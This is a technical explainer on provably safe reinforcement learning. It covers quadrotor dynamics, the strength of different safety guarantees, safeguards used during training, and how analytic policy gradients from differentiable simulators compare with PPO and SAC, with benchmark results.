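# Training provably safe reinforcement learning policies with analytic gradients through system dynamics

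## Policies, simulators and what "provably safe" means

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A program acts in an environment, receives a numerical score for each action, and adjusts itself to raise its scores. Engineers apply it to robots, vehicles and power systems, and usually train in simulation first because real-world training is slow and a failed attempt can break the machine. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not guarantee that the finished controller will avoid dangerous states. Provably safe reinforcement learning guarantees this with a mathematical proof, which holds for a stated model of the machine and its surroundings.

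Most reinforcement learning algorithms treat the simulator as a black box that takes an action and returns a result. Some newer simulators also return derivatives, which describe how much the next state would change if the action changed slightly. Training can use these derivatives to calculate how to improve the controller, often from fewer simulated steps. In *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Walter, Markgraf and colleagues combined this kind of training with safety proofs, which they say no one had done before.

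### A quadrotor in a room

Picture a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, that must hover in the middle of a room without touching the walls, floor or ceiling. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field with its own experiments, use a flat version of this machine that moves only sideways and up and down. Its *state* is the list of numbers needed to predict its motion:

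$$s=(x,\;z,\;\dot x,\;\dot z,\;\phi,\;\dot\phi),$$

the horizontal position, the height, the two velocities, the tilt angle and the rate at which the tilt changes. The *action* $a=(a_1,a_2)$ sets the thrust and steers the tilt. The *dynamics* are the equations that turn state and action into motion:

$$\ddot x = k a_1\sin\phi + w_1,\qquad \ddot z = -g + k a_1\cos\phi + w_2,\qquad \ddot\phi = -d_0\phi - d_1\dot\phi + n_0 a_2 .$$

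Here $g$ is gravity, $k$, $d_0$, $d_1$ and $n_0$ are constants of the machine, and $w=(w_1,w_2)$ is a *disturbance*, such as a gust of air. The disturbance may differ at every step but always stays in a known bounded set $\mathcal W$. A *simulator* is a program that advances these equations in short time steps, $s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t,w_t)$.

The *policy* $\pi_\theta$ is the controller: a function, usually a neural network with parameters $\theta$, that maps a state to an action or to a probability distribution from which the program draws an action. Each step earns a *reward* $r(s,a)$. In the benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues the reward is highest at the desired hover point, falls off exponentially with distance from it, and drops a little for larger actions. The *return* is the sum of rewards over a flight, with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less, and training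 looks for the parameters that maximise its expected value:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The states, actions, transition rule, reward and discount together form a *Markov decision process*, in which the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. This objective does not include the walls.

The *gradient* of $J$ is the vector of its partial derivatives with respect to $\theta$. It points in the direction where a small change in the parameters raises the return fastest, and training takes many small steps along it. For a function with several outputs, the derivatives form a matrix called the *Jacobian*. The quadrotor simulator takes a two-number action and returns a six-number state, so the Jacobian of the next state with respect to the action has six rows and two columns. A second, six-by-six Jacobian contains the derivatives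 with respect to the current state. One of its entries is $\Delta t\,k a_1\cos\phi$, the change in the next horizontal velocity per radian of tilt for a time step $\Delta t$. In level hover the thrust balances gravity, so $ka_1=g$, and with a step of 0.05 seconds a tilt of 0.1 radian adds about 5 centimetres per second of sideways speed.

*Backpropagation* computes such derivatives for a long chain of computations by applying the chain rule backwards from the final number, multiplying Jacobians along the way. In a simulated flight, the chain runs over time. If the simulator uses explicit Euler, the simplest stepping scheme, a tilt command changes the tilt rate at the next step, the tilt at the second, the horizontal velocity at the third, and the horizontal position only at the fourth. Computing how the command affected the position therefore requires applying the chain rule back through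 several states, which is called *backpropagation through time*.

### Gradients from samples and gradients from physics

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC) are two standard algorithms that need no derivatives of the dynamics. In PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed, the current policy flies for a stretch of steps with some randomness in its actions. The algorithm then estimates an advantage $\hat A_t$ for each action, meaning how much better things went than one would expect from that state on average, and builds its update on the estimator

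$$\hat g=\hat{\mathbb E}_t\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\hat A_t\big].$$

Actions that turned out better than expected become more probable. The formula does not contain the function $f$, so the physics affects the update only through the observed states and rewards. PPO makes several passes over the same data, which can change the policy too much, so it clips the objective to remove the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, typically 20%. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

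Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) introduced SAC in *Soft Actor-Critic*. SAC stores past transitions in a buffer and reuses them, whereas PPO collects fresh data for every round of updates. It uses the buffer to train a critic, a second network that estimates the future return of an action in a given state, and improves the policy by differentiating the critic with respect to the action. A bonus for randomness keeps the policy exploring. Walter and colleagues group SAC with PPO under the theorem behind the formula above. This oversimplifies slightly, because Haarnoja and colleagues considered that estimator for SAC but chose to differentiate through the critic instead. SAC is still sampling-based, since its critic is an approximation fitted entirely to sampled transitions. Learning physics this way takes a lot of data, and Haarnoja and colleagues note that even relatively simple tasks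 can take millions of steps with algorithms of this general type.

A *differentiable simulator* returns the two Jacobians $\partial s_{t+1}/\partial s_t$ and $\partial s_{t+1}/\partial a_t$ along with the next state. Backpropagating from the reward through the equations of motion to the policy's parameters then gives the *analytic policy gradient*. After a single flight, this gradient can show that leaning slightly left would have earned more reward under the gusts in that flight, whereas a sampling-based algorithm has to compare many noisy flights to find this out. The method needs dynamics and a reward with usable derivatives, and long flights or hard contacts can make the gradient unusable.

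### Three strengths of safety claim

"The quadrotor is safe" can mean quite different things, and the differences matter more than the choice of algorithm. The weakest common version concerns an average. The designer defines a cost $c$, for instance 1 for every time step outside the permitted region, and asks that the expected total stay below a threshold:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

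*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a review of both control theory and reinforcement learning, puts this condition at the lowest of its three safety levels, where the method only encourages safe behaviour. A policy that spends 50 steps outside the room on one flight in 500, and otherwise never leaves it, has an expected cost of 0.1, as does a policy that leaves for a single step on every tenth flight. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) objects that the constraint governs cumulative behaviour over a trajectory, while a collision happens at one point on it. The objection is weaker if the cost only counts violations, because the share of flights with any violation then cannot exceed $d$, by Markov's inequality. But if $c$ is a signed distance past the wall, negative inside the room, many steps well inside the room can cancel out a crash.

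A stronger claim puts a bound on the probability of a violation. In the notation of Brunke and colleagues, where a constraint holds when $c\le 0$, it reads

$$\Pr\big(c(s_t,a_t,w_t)\le 0\big)\ge p .$$

The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on whether $p$ is the probability of staying safe for one step or for a whole flight. If $p=0.999$ per step and violations are independent, a flight of 500 steps stays inside the room with a probability of about 0.61. This probability also assumes a distribution over gusts. Testing can give only probabilistic evidence like this. If 10,000 simulated flights finish without a crash, the crash probability is below roughly 0.0003 with 95% confidence, provided that later gusts follow the same distribution as the test gusts.

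The strongest claim contains no probability at all. Let $\mathcal S_s$ be the *safe state set*, the states that satisfy every safety specification, and let $\mathcal S_0$ be the states from which a flight may start. Then

$$\forall s_0\in\mathcal S_0,\;\;\forall w_0,w_1,\dots\in\mathcal W,\;\;\forall t:\quad s_t\in\mathcal S_s .$$

The safety statement must hold even for a sequence of gusts that would occur once in a million years. From here on, a controller is *provably safe* only if it has a proof of this statement. Krasowski and colleagues use the term more narrowly. They require hard guarantees during training as well as in operation, so they exclude methods that only verify a policy after training. The definition used here includes those methods, because their guarantees for the finished controller can be just as strong.

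Such a proof applies to the real quadrotor only if $\mathcal W$ contains the disturbances it meets and $f$ describes its dynamics correctly. A gust outside $\mathcal W$, or a cracked rotor that the model leaves out, voids the guarantee. Brunke and colleagues note that safety guarantees in general can come only from the assumptions in the problem's formulation. Krasowski and colleagues regard hard guarantees as generally unattainable when disturbances are unbounded, as with Gaussian noise. Making $\mathcal W$ very large as a precaution may leave the quadrotor hardly any permitted actions.

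The strongest safety claim is thus not always the right one to aim for. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation is catastrophic, such as a car collision, and finds soft constraints adequate where the system can recover, such as after a small overshoot in velocity. Soft methods also need no explicit model of the dynamics, which is reason enough to choose them for many systems.

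### Why a simulated crash still matters

A crash in simulation does no damage, so a policy can be trained without restrictions and given a *safeguard* only at deployment. A safeguard is a function that replaces any unsafe action with a safe one before the machine executes it. The safety proof would cover the deployed quadrotor just as fully as if the policy had also trained with the safeguard, but the quadrotor might perform worse.

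Suppose that a pillar stands between the quadrotor and its target. The short route leads through a gap that is passable in still air but too narrow for the worst gust in $\mathcal W$. The long route goes round the other side. Training without a safeguard rewards the short route, so the policy learns it. At deployment, the safeguard stops the quadrotor in front of the gap. The policy keeps steering towards the gap and the safeguard keeps correcting it, so the quadrotor hovers there safely but never reaches the target. Walter and colleagues safeguard during training because an unrestricted policy may come to rely on unsafe states or actions. When the safeguard removes these, the policy may perform worse or fail outright because it never learned an alternative.

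Two later works support using the same correction in training and operation. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained behind an idealised, minimally restrictive filter reaches the same performance in the limit as one trained directly under the hard constraints. The policy needs no information about the filter because it treats the filtered system as its environment. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) argues that a policy exposed to the consequences of each correction during training learns strategies that trigger few corrections. The filter in that work is a learned network, so the argument concerns performance and does not prove safety.

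The 2025 review of Lyapunov and barrier methods instead recommends soft penalties during training and a hard filter only at execution. This can work if the penalties keep the policy far enough from danger that the filter rarely acts. In the pillar example, success would depend on whether the penalty discourages the policy from using the gap, and a penalty tuned on average gusts might not.

A policy trained behind a safeguard may come to depend on it and perform poorly without it, according to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024). This dependence is a serious problem if someone later removes the safeguard to save computation, but hardly matters otherwise. Krasowski and colleagues add that an agent free to explore unsafe actions may in some cases learn more about the dynamics.

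Their benchmark gives some idea of the net effect. They trained five algorithm variants, including PPO and SAC, on the flat quadrotor and on a pendulum, with ten random seeds each. Without safeguards, the policies still violated the constraints after their rewards had levelled off. With safeguards, there were no violations, rewards started higher, and training converged about as fast or faster. On the quadrotor, adding a small penalty for each correction raised the average reward of the safeguarded runs above that of the unsafeguarded ones. In both tasks, though, the goal is to settle at a point inside the safe set, so staying safe largely helps to earn reward. A task like the one with the pillar would be a harder test.

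### Where safety can enter

A designer can intervene at three places. The first is the executed action, where a safeguard protects the machine whatever the policy proposes, even if the network is untrained. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) gives an example for a system with known dynamics and no disturbance. Before each action, the program simulates the result and checks that a backup controller could still bring the robot safely to rest from there. If the check fails, the backup controller acts instead. This safeguard requires computation at every step and adds a function between the policy and the simulator that an analytic gradient has to pass through.

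Safety can also be built into the training objective. A penalty or a constraint on expected cost discourages the policy from entering unsafe states, and no separate safety mechanism has to run alongside the policy in operation. Bastani observes that such methods typically do not guarantee safety. Krasowski and colleagues note that a safety term in the reward can fail because the designer may overlook a detail or the policy may meet states in operation that it never saw in training.

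The remaining option is to prove that the finished policy is safe. If the proof succeeds, the quadrotor is provably safe without a filter. Bastani names two difficulties. Checking safety from every starting state can take time exponential in the number of state variables, and in 2019 many existing approaches worked for only a few variables. When verification fails, it also provides no way to repair the policy.

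## How analytic policy gradients are computed and when they can be trusted

A sampling-based gradient and an analytic gradient are two estimates of the same quantity, the derivative of the expected return with respect to the policy's parameters. Suppose a program simulates $N$ flights of the quadrotor, and flight $i$ earns the discounted return $R_i$. The sampling-based estimate is on the left, the analytic one on the right:

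$$\hat g_0=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(R_i-b)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t^i\mid s_t^i),\qquad \hat g_1=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta R_i .$$

The baseline $b$ in the left formula, such as the return of a flight without exploration noise, reduces the variance of the estimate without changing its mean. PPO refines this formula by using an advantage for each action instead of the whole flight's return.

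A random draw has no derivative, so the right formula cannot be applied directly to random actions. The usual solution is the *reparameterisation trick*, in which the program first draws noise $\varepsilon_t$ from a standard normal distribution and then sets $a_t=\mu_\theta(s_t)+\sigma\varepsilon_t$, where $\mu_\theta$ is the network's output and $\sigma$ is the size of the exploration noise. For given noise and gusts, the whole flight is then an ordinary function of $\theta$.

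### Unrolling the dynamics

A change in $\theta$ changes each action directly. It also changes the states in which the policy chooses its later actions. Deng (2026), in *Backpropagating Through Simulation*, writes both effects as a recursion, which for constant $\sigma$ reads

$$\frac{da_t}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial\mu_\theta}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial\mu_\theta}{\partial s_t}\frac{ds_t}{d\theta},\qquad \frac{ds_{t+1}}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_t}\frac{ds_t}{d\theta}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_t}\frac{da_t}{d\theta},\qquad \frac{ds_0}{d\theta}=0 .$$

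Inserting the first equation into the second, and repeating this for every step up to $T$, gives

$$\frac{ds_T}{d\theta}=\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}A_{T-1}A_{T-2}\cdots A_{k+1}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k}\,\frac{\partial\mu_\theta(s_k)}{\partial\theta},\qquad A_t=\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_t}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_t}\frac{\partial\mu_\theta}{\partial s_t}.$$

Each term of the sum traces the effect of the parameters through one action. A change in the parameters changes action $k$, which changes the next state, and the product of matrices propagates that change to step $T$. The matrix $A_t$ is the Jacobian of one step, including the policy's reaction to the changed state.

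Running the recursion forwards means carrying a matrix with one row per state variable and one column per parameter. For the quadrotor and a network with 5,000 parameters, that is 30,000 numbers. Backpropagation through time starts at the end of the flight and carries only $\lambda_t$, the derivative of the return with respect to the state at time $t$, which is six numbers:

$$\lambda_t=\gamma^t\Big(\frac{\partial r}{\partial s_t}+\frac{\partial r}{\partial a_t}\frac{\partial\mu_\theta}{\partial s_t}\Big)+\lambda_{t+1}A_t,\qquad \nabla_\theta R=\sum_t\Big(\gamma^t\frac{\partial r}{\partial a_t}+\lambda_{t+1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_t}\Big)\frac{\partial\mu_\theta(s_t)}{\partial\theta}.$$

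The result is the same, but the backward pass needs every intermediate state of the flight, so the program has to store or recompute them.

### A worked example

Take a system with a single state variable that grows by 20% per step if nobody acts, $x'=1.2x+a$, where $x'$ is the next state. The policy is $a=-\theta x$ with one parameter. The start is $x_0=1$, and training should minimise the loss $x_1^2+x_2^2$. Policy and dynamics together multiply the state by $m=1.2-\theta$ at each step, so $x_1=m$, $x_2=m^2$, and the loss is $m^2+m^4$. Its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is

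$$-(2m+4m^3),$$

which equals −2.772 at $\theta=0.5$, where $m=0.7$.

Backpropagation gives the same number without the closed formula. The derivative of the loss with respect to $x_2$ is $2x_2=0.98$. The total derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $2x_1=1.4$ directly plus $0.98\times0.7=0.686$ through $x_2$, or 2.086. The direct derivatives of $x_1$ and $x_2$ with respect to $\theta$ are $-x_0=-1$ and $-x_1=-0.7$, so the gradient is $2.086\times(-1)+0.98\times(-0.7)=-2.772$. As a check, raising $\theta$ to 0.51 lowers the loss from 0.7301 to 0.7028, a drop of 0.0273, and the gradient gives an estimate of 0.0277.

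Over long horizons, the same calculation can produce gradients that are too large or too small to be useful. The state at step 50 is $m^{50}$, and its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $-50\,m^{49}$. The magnitude of this derivative is about 380,000 when $\theta=0$ (so $m=1.2$), but only about one millionth when $m=0.7$. These problems are known as *exploding* and *vanishing* gradients.

The exploded derivative is mathematically correct, but it is accurate only very close to the current parameters. At $\theta=0$ the state at step 50 is about 9,100. A straight-line extrapolation from there gives −28,800 at $\theta=0.1$, where the true value is 117. A common precaution is to shorten the gradient vector before each update. This limits the damage from a single update but doesn't change the gradient's direction, which the most sensitive steps still dominate. *Accelerated Policy Learning with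 Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (Xu, Makoviychuk and colleagues, 2022) reports a gradient norm above one million for a simulated humanoid running for 1,000 steps.

### Variance and bias

The variance of a gradient estimate measures how much it varies from one batch of flights to the next. Its bias is the error that remains after averaging over infinitely many batches. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) uses both to work out which estimator suits which physical system.

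On smooth dynamics, the analytic gradient usually has lower variance than the sampling-based one. Suppose the reward is linear in a single action, with slope $c$, and the policy adds normally distributed noise to that action. Every analytic sample equals $c$, so one flight is enough. A sampling-based sample equals $c\,\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the noise divided by its standard deviation. This is right on average but has variance $2c^2$, so reducing the standard error to 10% of $c$ takes 200 flights, and more if the action has more dimensions. Suh and colleagues prove an upper bound on the sampling-based variance that grows with the number of steps times the dimension but does not depend on how steep the dynamics are.

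The analytic gradient depends on steepness, and this can reverse the comparison. In one of Suh and colleagues' examples, a block pushes another block through a contact modelled as a spring. A stiffer spring produces larger derivatives, which make the analytic gradient scatter more. The analytic gradient optimised the push better with a spring constant of 10, but the sampling-based gradient did better with 1,000. Chaos can have a similar effect even when no single step is steep. For a double pendulum, whose motion is extremely sensitive to its starting state, the analytic gradient became noisier than the sampling-based one as the horizon grew. In such a system, the average over many noisy trajectories can still have a moderate, useful slope even though each trajectory has an enormous one.

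A discontinuity in the dynamics is worse than noise because it can bias the analytic gradient. The sampling-based gradient remains unbiased, provided that the policy itself is smooth. Suh and colleagues demonstrate this with a step function, and a similar example works for the quadrotor. Suppose a flight earns a bonus of 1 if it ends above a certain height and nothing otherwise, and the final height varies around its target with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. If the target is exactly at that height, half the flights earn the bonus, and raising the target increases the average bonus at a rate of about 4 per metre. Yet a tiny change in any single flight's final height would leave its bonus unchanged, so each flight has a derivative of zero. The analytic gradient is therefore zero, and because all samples agree, its sample variance is also zero and doesn't reveal the error.

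Replacing the step with a steep ramp removes the bias in theory but not in practice. Suppose the bonus rises from 0 to 1 over one millimetre. The slope on the ramp is 1,000 per metre, but only about 0.4% of flights end there. About two in three batches of 100 flights miss the ramp entirely and give a gradient of zero. If one flight hits it, the estimate is 10. The average over all possible batches is correct, but a typical batch gives a wrong estimate that does not look noisy. Suh and colleagues call this *empirical bias*.

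Friction and contact produce such steps in real machines. In the standard model of dry friction, the force flips direction when the sliding velocity changes sign. Many simulators replace this jump with a narrow ramp, and a narrower ramp is more realistic but has a worse gradient. Geometry also causes jumps. A ball thrown near the top of a wall either clears it or bounces back. When Suh and colleagues optimised such a throw for distance, the analytic gradient method stalled where the objective was flat, while the sampling-based method found the optimum. In another task, a ball had to strike a pivoting bar as far from the centre as possible. The analytic gradient moved the aim outwards until the ball missed the bar, and the optimiser could not recover.

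Xu and colleagues point out that ending a simulation early when the machine fails also makes the return discontinuous. A quadrotor in free flight has smooth dynamics, but if the program stops each flight at the first touch of a wall, the return drops suddenly there. A policy that never reaches the wall avoids this discontinuity.

### Mixing the two estimates

Many physical systems are smooth almost everywhere and jump only at a few places. Suh and colleagues therefore combine the two gradients,

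$$\hat g_\alpha=\alpha\,\hat g_1+(1-\alpha)\,\hat g_0,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1,$$

and choose $\alpha$ anew at each update. Minimising the variance alone gives $\alpha=\hat\sigma_0^2/(\hat\sigma_0^2+\hat\sigma_1^2)$, where $\hat\sigma_0^2$ and $\hat\sigma_1^2$ are the measured variances of the sampling-based and the analytic gradient. In the bonus example this rule fails badly, because the analytic gradient has a measured variance of zero and receives all the weight. The method therefore adds a condition,

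$$\epsilon+\alpha\,\lVert\hat g_1-\hat g_0\rVert\le\gamma .$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a confidence bound on the error of the sampling-based gradient, and $\gamma$ is the error the designer accepts. If the two gradients disagree strongly, $\alpha$ must shrink. If there are too few samples for even the sampling-based gradient to meet the tolerance, $\alpha$ becomes zero. With this rule, the mixed estimator avoided the failures in the ball tasks. It also learned slightly faster than the sampling-based gradient in a tennis-like task with a 21-parameter policy and 200 steps, where policies trained with the purely analytic gradient still missed many balls.

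*Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) repeated these experiments and confirmed that empirical bias exists and that weighting by variance alone fails in the tasks designed to show it. But the tolerance $\gamma$ needed separate tuning for each task, with values from 0.005 to 100 million. With small batches, such as ten samples, the rule often discarded the analytic gradient even where it was good. The paper proposes a different check, which compares the scatter of the returns with the scatter of the slopes. In the bonus example, the returns vary between 0 and 1 while the slopes do not vary, which is impossible for a smooth function, so the check switches to the sampling-based gradient. A single setting of this check worked for all of the original tasks.

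Onoda and colleagues also conclude that variance is the main obstacle in their benchmarks and that empirical bias matters little. They trained a pole on a cart, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant", and made the ground contact 50 times stiffer for the hopper and 10 times stiffer for the ant than in earlier work. They weighted the analytic and sampling-based gradients by their variance, separately for each time step and action dimension, without checking for discontinuities. This gave the best results on the ant and improved on ordinary variance weighting on the hopper, where the purely sampling-based gradient beat the purely analytic one. The tuned method of Suh and colleagues did no better than ordinary variance weighting.

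That conclusion holds better for the benchmarks than for contact in general. The benchmarks' simulator softens contact, and variance weighting stalled in the paper's own experiments on the tennis task, where the paddle either hits the ball or misses it. For a system without contact, such as a quadrotor in free flight, both papers suggest that the danger is a long chain of steps and the remedy is to control the variance.

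### Cutting the flight into short windows

The most influential remedy shortens the chain. Xu and colleagues introduced the *short-horizon actor-critic* (SHAC), which trains a policy, the actor, together with a critic $V_\phi(s)$, which, unlike SAC's critic, rates a state and not an action in it. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The program runs $N$ simulations in parallel for a short window of $h$ steps. Xu and colleagues found that 64 simulations and 32 steps worked for all their tasks. Each simulation continues from the state where its previous window ended, so the robot still experiences whole episodes.
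2. It adds up the discounted rewards in each window and adds the critic's value of the final state, which stands for everything after the window. The loss for the policy is

$$\mathcal L_\theta=-\frac{1}{Nh}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\sum_{t=t_0}^{t_0+h-1}\gamma^{t-t_0}r(s_t^i,a_t^i)+\gamma^hV_\phi(s^i_{t_0+h})\Big].$$

3. It backpropagates this loss through the critic, the simulator and the policy to the start of the window and stops there. The starting state counts as a constant, even though earlier actions produced it. This cut in the computation graph, the record of operations that backpropagation follows, limits the number of Jacobians in any product to $h$.
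4. It updates the policy once with the resulting gradient.
5. It trains the critic on the same data. The target for each state is a weighted average of estimates that use one, two or more actual rewards before falling back on the critic. A slowly changing copy of the critic supplies the values in these estimates and in the policy loss, which steadies the training.

The critic is a smooth function, so its slope at the end of the window reflects the long-term consequences of an action without the jumps and spikes of a 1,000-step simulation. But the critic's errors carry over into the gradient. Without the critic, the algorithm optimised only the next few steps and learned no reasonable policy on any of the four main tasks. Averaging over parallel simulations reduces the gradient's variance, and running them together keeps a graphics processor busy.

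The window length is a compromise. Xu and colleagues tried six lengths from 4 to 128 steps on the ant, with the same number of samples per round, and got the best policies with 16 and 32. Very short windows rely almost entirely on the critic, which can fail, as Deng found in a navigation task with 100-step episodes. With a critic and 10-step windows, the policy never reached the goal, while with 50-step windows it always did. Each of these results comes from a single training run. Replacing the critic with the rewards that actually followed the window gave 90% success even with 10-step windows.

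### Later versions

Georgiev, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Horizon Actor-Critic for Policy Learning in Contact-Rich Differentiable Simulation*, made the window length adapt to the task. They bound the gap between the analytic and the sampling-based gradient by

$$H\,B_r\,B_\pi\Big(\tfrac12+B_f^{\,H-1}\Big),$$

where $H$ is the window length and $B_r$, $B_\pi$ and $B_f$ limit the steepness of the reward, the policy and the dynamics. If $B_f$ exceeds 1, the bound grows exponentially with $H$, just as the derivative did in the worked example. A first version simply ended the window whenever the robot made a stiff contact. This worked for one simulation but not for many in parallel, because their windows ended at different times. The final algorithm, AHAC, adds a constraint to the policy's objective that limits the size of the contact Jacobian. The multipliers that enforce the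 constraint also adjust one window length shared by all simulations. In tests with the ant, the best length for SHAC was about 28 steps, roughly one period of its gait. Setting SHAC to the final length that AHAC had found helped less than letting the length vary during training.

*Soft analytic policy optimisation* (SAPO) changes the objective rather than the window length. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning in Differentiable Multiphysics Simulation*, Xing, Luk and Oh (2024) add a bonus for randomness to every reward in the window, as SAC does, and train the critic to predict future bonuses as well. They expected the extra randomness to smooth the landscape and keep the policy from settling into poor local optima. SAPO's engineering changes include letting the amount of exploration noise depend on the state and replacing SHAC's slowly changing copy of the critic with a pair of critics.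 SAPO updates the policy using the average of the pair's values and trains the critics using the lower one. On a task where a robot hand folds a piece of dough, SHAC scored 33, the version with only the engineering changes scored 56, and the full method scored 90. The engineering changes made little difference on rigid-body locomotion.

*Accelerating Visual-Policy Learning through Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2025) shows that part of the gradient may be unnecessary. It changes one line of SHAC to treat the policy's input as a constant during backpropagation, so the gradient still passes through the physics but ignores how the policy would react to a changed state. Over five random seeds on low-dimensional tasks, this performed about as well as the original SHAC. In the worked example, the change gives a gradient of −3.262 instead of −2.772, which has the same sign. The simplification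 probably needs SHAC's short windows, though. Over 50 steps at $\theta=0.5$, the full derivative of the last state is about a millionth in magnitude, but the simplified one would be about 18,000 because it leaves out the policy's stabilising reaction.

### How many simulation steps it saves

Deng made the most recent direct comparison with PPO, on four tasks without contact. The table gives the number of environment steps before the return first crossed a threshold and the average return at the end of training.

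| Task | Steps, PPO | Steps, analytic | Ratio | Final return, PPO | Final return, analytic | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass on a line | 69,120 | 38,400 | 1.80 | −7.14 | −5.66 | near-solved by both |
| Point mass among obstacles | 263,360 | 192,000 | 1.37 | −64.89 | −14.59 | −10 |
| Moving a T-shaped block | 147,456 | 138,240 | 1.07 | −12.29 | 0.29 | −1 |
| Seven-joint robot arm | 1,000,000 | 230,400 | 4.34 | −0.09 | 0.73 | 0.5 |

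The savings in steps are modest, and the final returns differ more. The analytic method also needed 3.9 to 15.9 times fewer parameter updates, but this is a poor guide to total computation because each update requires freshly simulated episodes and a backward pass through them, whereas PPO makes many updates from the same data.

These numbers deserve caution. When a run never reached the threshold, Deng reports the whole training budget as its step count. PPO's average final return was below the threshold on the last three tasks, so some of its step counts may be training budgets, and the analytic method's true savings could be larger. On the obstacle task, the analytic method's average final return was also below the threshold, which makes that ratio hard to interpret. Both algorithms used the same learning rate and only four parallel simulations, which may not suit PPO. The preprint also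 still leaves the graphics processor and code version blank.

Earlier work found much larger gains in sample efficiency on harder tasks. In 2022 Xu and colleagues compared SHAC with PPO and SAC on a cart-pole, an ant, a humanoid and a second humanoid whose lower body has 152 simulated muscles. They tuned every algorithm and averaged five runs. SHAC was the most sample-efficient on all four tasks. On the muscle-driven humanoid it matched PPO's reward after 1.7 million steps, while PPO needed 382 times as many steps and SAC 170 times as many. An advantage this large is plausible with 152 action dimensions, since the variance of sampling-based gradient estimates grows with the dimension. Backpropagation over longer windows without a critic solved only the cart-pole. On the ant it converged to a policy that leaned forward and stood still.

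In 2024, Georgiev and colleagues compared final performance rather than speed. AHAC earned 40% more reward than PPO across five locomotion tasks, and a little over 60% more on the muscle-driven humanoid. On the ant, PPO and SAC still trailed AHAC after 3 billion steps. Xing and colleagues gave all methods the same number of steps on six tasks, four of which involved soft materials or fluids. SAPO performed best on all six. On the ant, its average return was 4,536, compared with 3,621 for SHAC and 2,049 for PPO.

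In that comparison, however, SHAC lost to SAC on two tasks. SAC scored 70.5 and SHAC −2.5 at turning a cube with a robot hand, and both PPO and SAC did better than SHAC at moving a container of fluid. Even SAPO, which scored 221.7 on the cube task, only learned to catch the cube and keep it from falling. Access to derivatives therefore does not guarantee faster learning, and the hopper with stiff contact in Onoda and colleagues' 2026 experiments is another counterexample. The savings are most credible for smooth systems with many actions and short windows.

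### Fewer steps and less time

Analytic gradients may reduce computing time by much less than they reduce the number of simulation steps. On the muscle-driven humanoid, SHAC used 382 times fewer steps than PPO but only about 17 times less time (35 minutes against about ten hours), so each step took about 22 times as long overall. The backward pass took about twice as long as the forward pass, which accounts for a factor of three. Fewer parallel simulations and the training of the networks presumably account for much of the rest. On the cart-pole, the sampling-based algorithms were competitive on time despite using more steps. Deng reports no computing times.

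Memory also limits the method, because a simulator may take many small internal steps for each action and the backward pass needs their results. Xing and colleagues save memory by storing only some of the states and rerunning the simulation to recover the ones in between, which takes more time.

A safeguard makes each environment step take longer to compute, so an algorithm that needs fewer steps saves more time when a safeguard is used. Differentiating through the safeguard also takes time, which offsets part of that saving.

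### Simulators that return derivatives

Several GPU simulators can supply the Jacobians, and Xing and colleagues compared them in late 2024. Brax simulates jointed rigid bodies with simple collision shapes and is differentiable. MJX is a version of the physics engine MuJoCo that builds on Brax. Xing and colleagues listed it as only partly differentiable at the time because its gradients had stability problems. Warp, from NVIDIA, is a programming library for building simulators. It records a simulation's operations and automatically generates the backward-pass code. Warp succeeds DFlex, the simulator that Xu and colleagues built for SHAC.

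For the robot arm, Deng used the physics engine Newton, which runs on Warp, and had to write code to connect Warp's derivatives to PyTorch, the library used to train the network. The arm touched nothing and the program computed only its geometry, so this experiment does not test Newton's gradients during contact.

DFlex shows how a simulator can smooth contact. A rigid floor would exert no force until the moment of touch and then any force necessary to stop the body. DFlex lets bodies sink into each other slightly and pushes them apart with a damped spring:

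$$\mathbf f_c=(-k_n+k_d\,\dot d)\min(d,0)\,\mathbf n,\qquad \mathbf f_t=-\frac{\mathbf v_t}{\lVert\mathbf v_t\rVert}\min\big(k_t\lVert\mathbf v_t\rVert,\;\mu\lVert\mathbf f_c\rVert\big).$$

The depth $d$ is negative when the bodies overlap, $\dot d$ is its rate of change, and $\mathbf n$ is the surface normal. The constants $k_n$ and $k_d$ set the stiffness and damping. In the second formula, the friction force grows in proportion to the sliding velocity $\mathbf v_t$, with slope $k_t$, until it reaches the usual limit $\mu\lVert\mathbf f_c\rVert$, so it no longer flips abruptly when the sliding direction changes. Increasing $k_n$ and $k_t$ makes the simulation more realistic but the derivatives steeper.

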